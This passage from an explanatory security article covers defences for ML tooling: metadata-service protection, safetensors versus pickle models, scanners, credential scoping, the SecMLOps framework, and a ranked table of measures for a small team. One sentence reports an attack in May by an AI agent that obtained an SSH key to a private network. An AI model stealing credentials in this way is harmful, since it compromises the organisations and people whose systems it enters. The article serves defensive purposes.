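A team can also protect the cloud metadata service itself, which helps no matter which program has the flaw. On Amazon, administrators can turn off the older version of the service so that every request needs a token, which a redirect can't supply. This may break older software, and it doesn't stop an attacker who can run code on the machine, because that code can request a token too.

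A stricter option is a firewall rule that stops a program from contacting the metadata service at all. This suits programs that don't need cloud credentials. A tracking server that stores models in the cloud usually needs credentials, so the team would have to supply them another way.

### Models that can't run code, and models that can

JFrog advises companies to allow only model formats that can't run code, such as safetensors. It says it has seen malicious models on Hugging Face aimed at data scientists. Switching formats removes the danger from the weights file, but the team has to convert its old models, and a model with a new design may still need to run Python code from its author.

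For companies that can't switch, JFrog suggests scanning models with picklescan, a free tool, before accepting them. JFrog also sells its own scanner. Scanning is cheap and can catch known attacks, but a clean result is weak evidence that a model is safe. A tool for pickle files won't find code in a Keras layer, for example, and Hugging Face's scanners missed the malicious Skops files. Scanners can also flag harmless files.

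An attacker can get past a list of dangerous functions with just one that nobody thought to include. A list of trusted modules can fail too, as it did in Keras.

If a company has to run a model it doesn't trust, it should give that model its own container, as KServe did in JFrog's tests. Separate containers use more memory and take more work to manage. A model can still escape through a kernel flaw, and its code can steal any cloud credentials held in its container, even if that container is well isolated from the others.

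### When attackers arrive before the patch

The first attack on marimo's terminal came less than ten hours after the advisory, and a team in London could have been asleep for most of that time. Automatic updates might have helped, but they can break a team's code, and they install faulty or malicious releases as quickly as good ones.

A team can often cut off access to a server faster than it can test an update, provided it knows the server exists. Sysdig recommends keeping an inventory of notebook tools. Useful details to record are each server's version, who can reach it, which credentials it holds and who can turn it off. A scan of the company's network and cloud accounts will find many servers, but it will miss laptops that are switched off and anything researchers start after the scan.

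Someone also has to read the projects' own advisories, because attackers can exploit a flaw before it has a CVE number, as they did with marimo.

Sysdig advises replacing all the passwords and keys on any marimo server that was open to the internet. Credentials that expire automatically are better than permanent ones, but the attacker on the decoy found the keys so quickly that even ones lasting an hour would have worked. Limiting what each credential can do is more reliable. In the May attack by an AI agent, for example, credentials that could read only training data wouldn't have given the attacker the SSH key to the private network. But somebody has to work out exactly which permissions each job needs, and mistakes will make jobs fail.

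Sysdig, which sells attack detection, says the most effective measures when attacks begin within hours are detecting attacks in progress, separating networks and replacing credentials quickly. Its evidence is strongest for separating networks, because the attackers found decoys that anyone could reach. Detection would have helped in the September attack, which lasted nine hours, but in April a team would have needed to react very fast.

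### What SecMLOps proposes

SecMLOps would build many of these precautions into a company's normal work. Zhang and colleagues divide a machine-learning project into planning, design, development and deployment, and define eight roles with security tasks at each stage. During planning, for example, the team lists what it needs to protect, rates the likelihood and impact of six kinds of threat to each item, and chooses controls such as encryption and restricted access.

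The framework also calls for records of where every dataset and model came from, and old versions the team can restore. These would help a company recover if an attacker tampered with its model registry, as in JFrog's scenario.

Zhang and colleagues applied SecMLOps to a system that detects pedestrians for self-driving cars. They analysed threats such as poisoned training images, altered models and pictures designed to fool the detector, and they report that poisoning 5–10% of the data can seriously harm the detector's performance. These tests are worthwhile, but they mainly cover attacks on the model, so they don't show whether SecMLOps would prevent XSS in a notebook or a missing login on a tracking server. An experiment on one detector also can't show whether companies with these eight roles suffer fewer break-ins.

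### A small team on one cloud machine

Suppose four data scientists share a rented Amazon machine running JupyterLab and MLflow. They have opened both programs to the internet so they can work from home, and MLflow has no login. One of them is also trying out marimo on the machine. The machine's cloud credentials give read access to most of the company's storage.

The table ranks five measures the team could take. The two MLflow flaws affected different versions, so each column assumes the team was running a version with that flaw.

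| Measure | MLflow webhook | marimo terminal | MLflow recipe | JupyterLab button | Malicious pickle model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Take the servers off the public internet | Stops it | Stops it | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| 2. Install updates promptly | Stops it if the update comes first | Probably too late | Stops it | Stops it | No effect |
| 3. Restrict the cloud credentials and require a metadata token | Stops the theft by redirect | Limits the loss | Limits the loss | Limits the loss | Limits the loss |
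| 4. Accept only safetensors models | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Stops it |
| 5. Install XSSGuard | No effect | No effect | Stops it | Probably stops it | No effect |

**Taking the servers off the internet** comes first because it stops both of the attacks in the table that criminals are known to have tried. It would also protect against similar flaws that nobody has discovered yet. The team doesn't need a complicated network for this. By default, MLflow accepts connections only from its own machine, and notebooks on that machine can still use it. The data scientists can open the web pages from home through an SSH tunnel, an encrypted connection that makes a remote program appear to be on their own computer. They have to run one extra command when they start work.

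**Installing updates promptly** would stop three of the five attacks, more than any other measure. It ranks second because the team stays exposed until the developers release a fix and the team installs it. There are also no public reports of criminals using the recipe or button flaws.

**Restricted credentials** would stop just one attack outright, but they are the only measure that helps in every column. The team should give the machine access to its own project's storage and nothing else. It should also run MLflow under a separate account from the notebooks, so that code in a kernel can't simply read or change MLflow's files.

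**Accepting only safetensors** would stop an attack that the first two measures don't address. It is less urgent for a team that trains its own models than for one that downloads new ones every week.

**XSSGuard** comes last because it is experimental and updates already fix the two flaws it would probably block. Its PyPI page lists the recipe flaw as one of them. It should also block a malicious button in a cell's output, because JupyterLab doesn't receive clicks made inside the separate frame where XSSGuard puts that output, but a button in a Markdown file would still work. The extension would be more useful to a team that has already taken its servers off the internet and often opens other people's notebooks and datasets, since an attacker would then need someone on the team to open a file.
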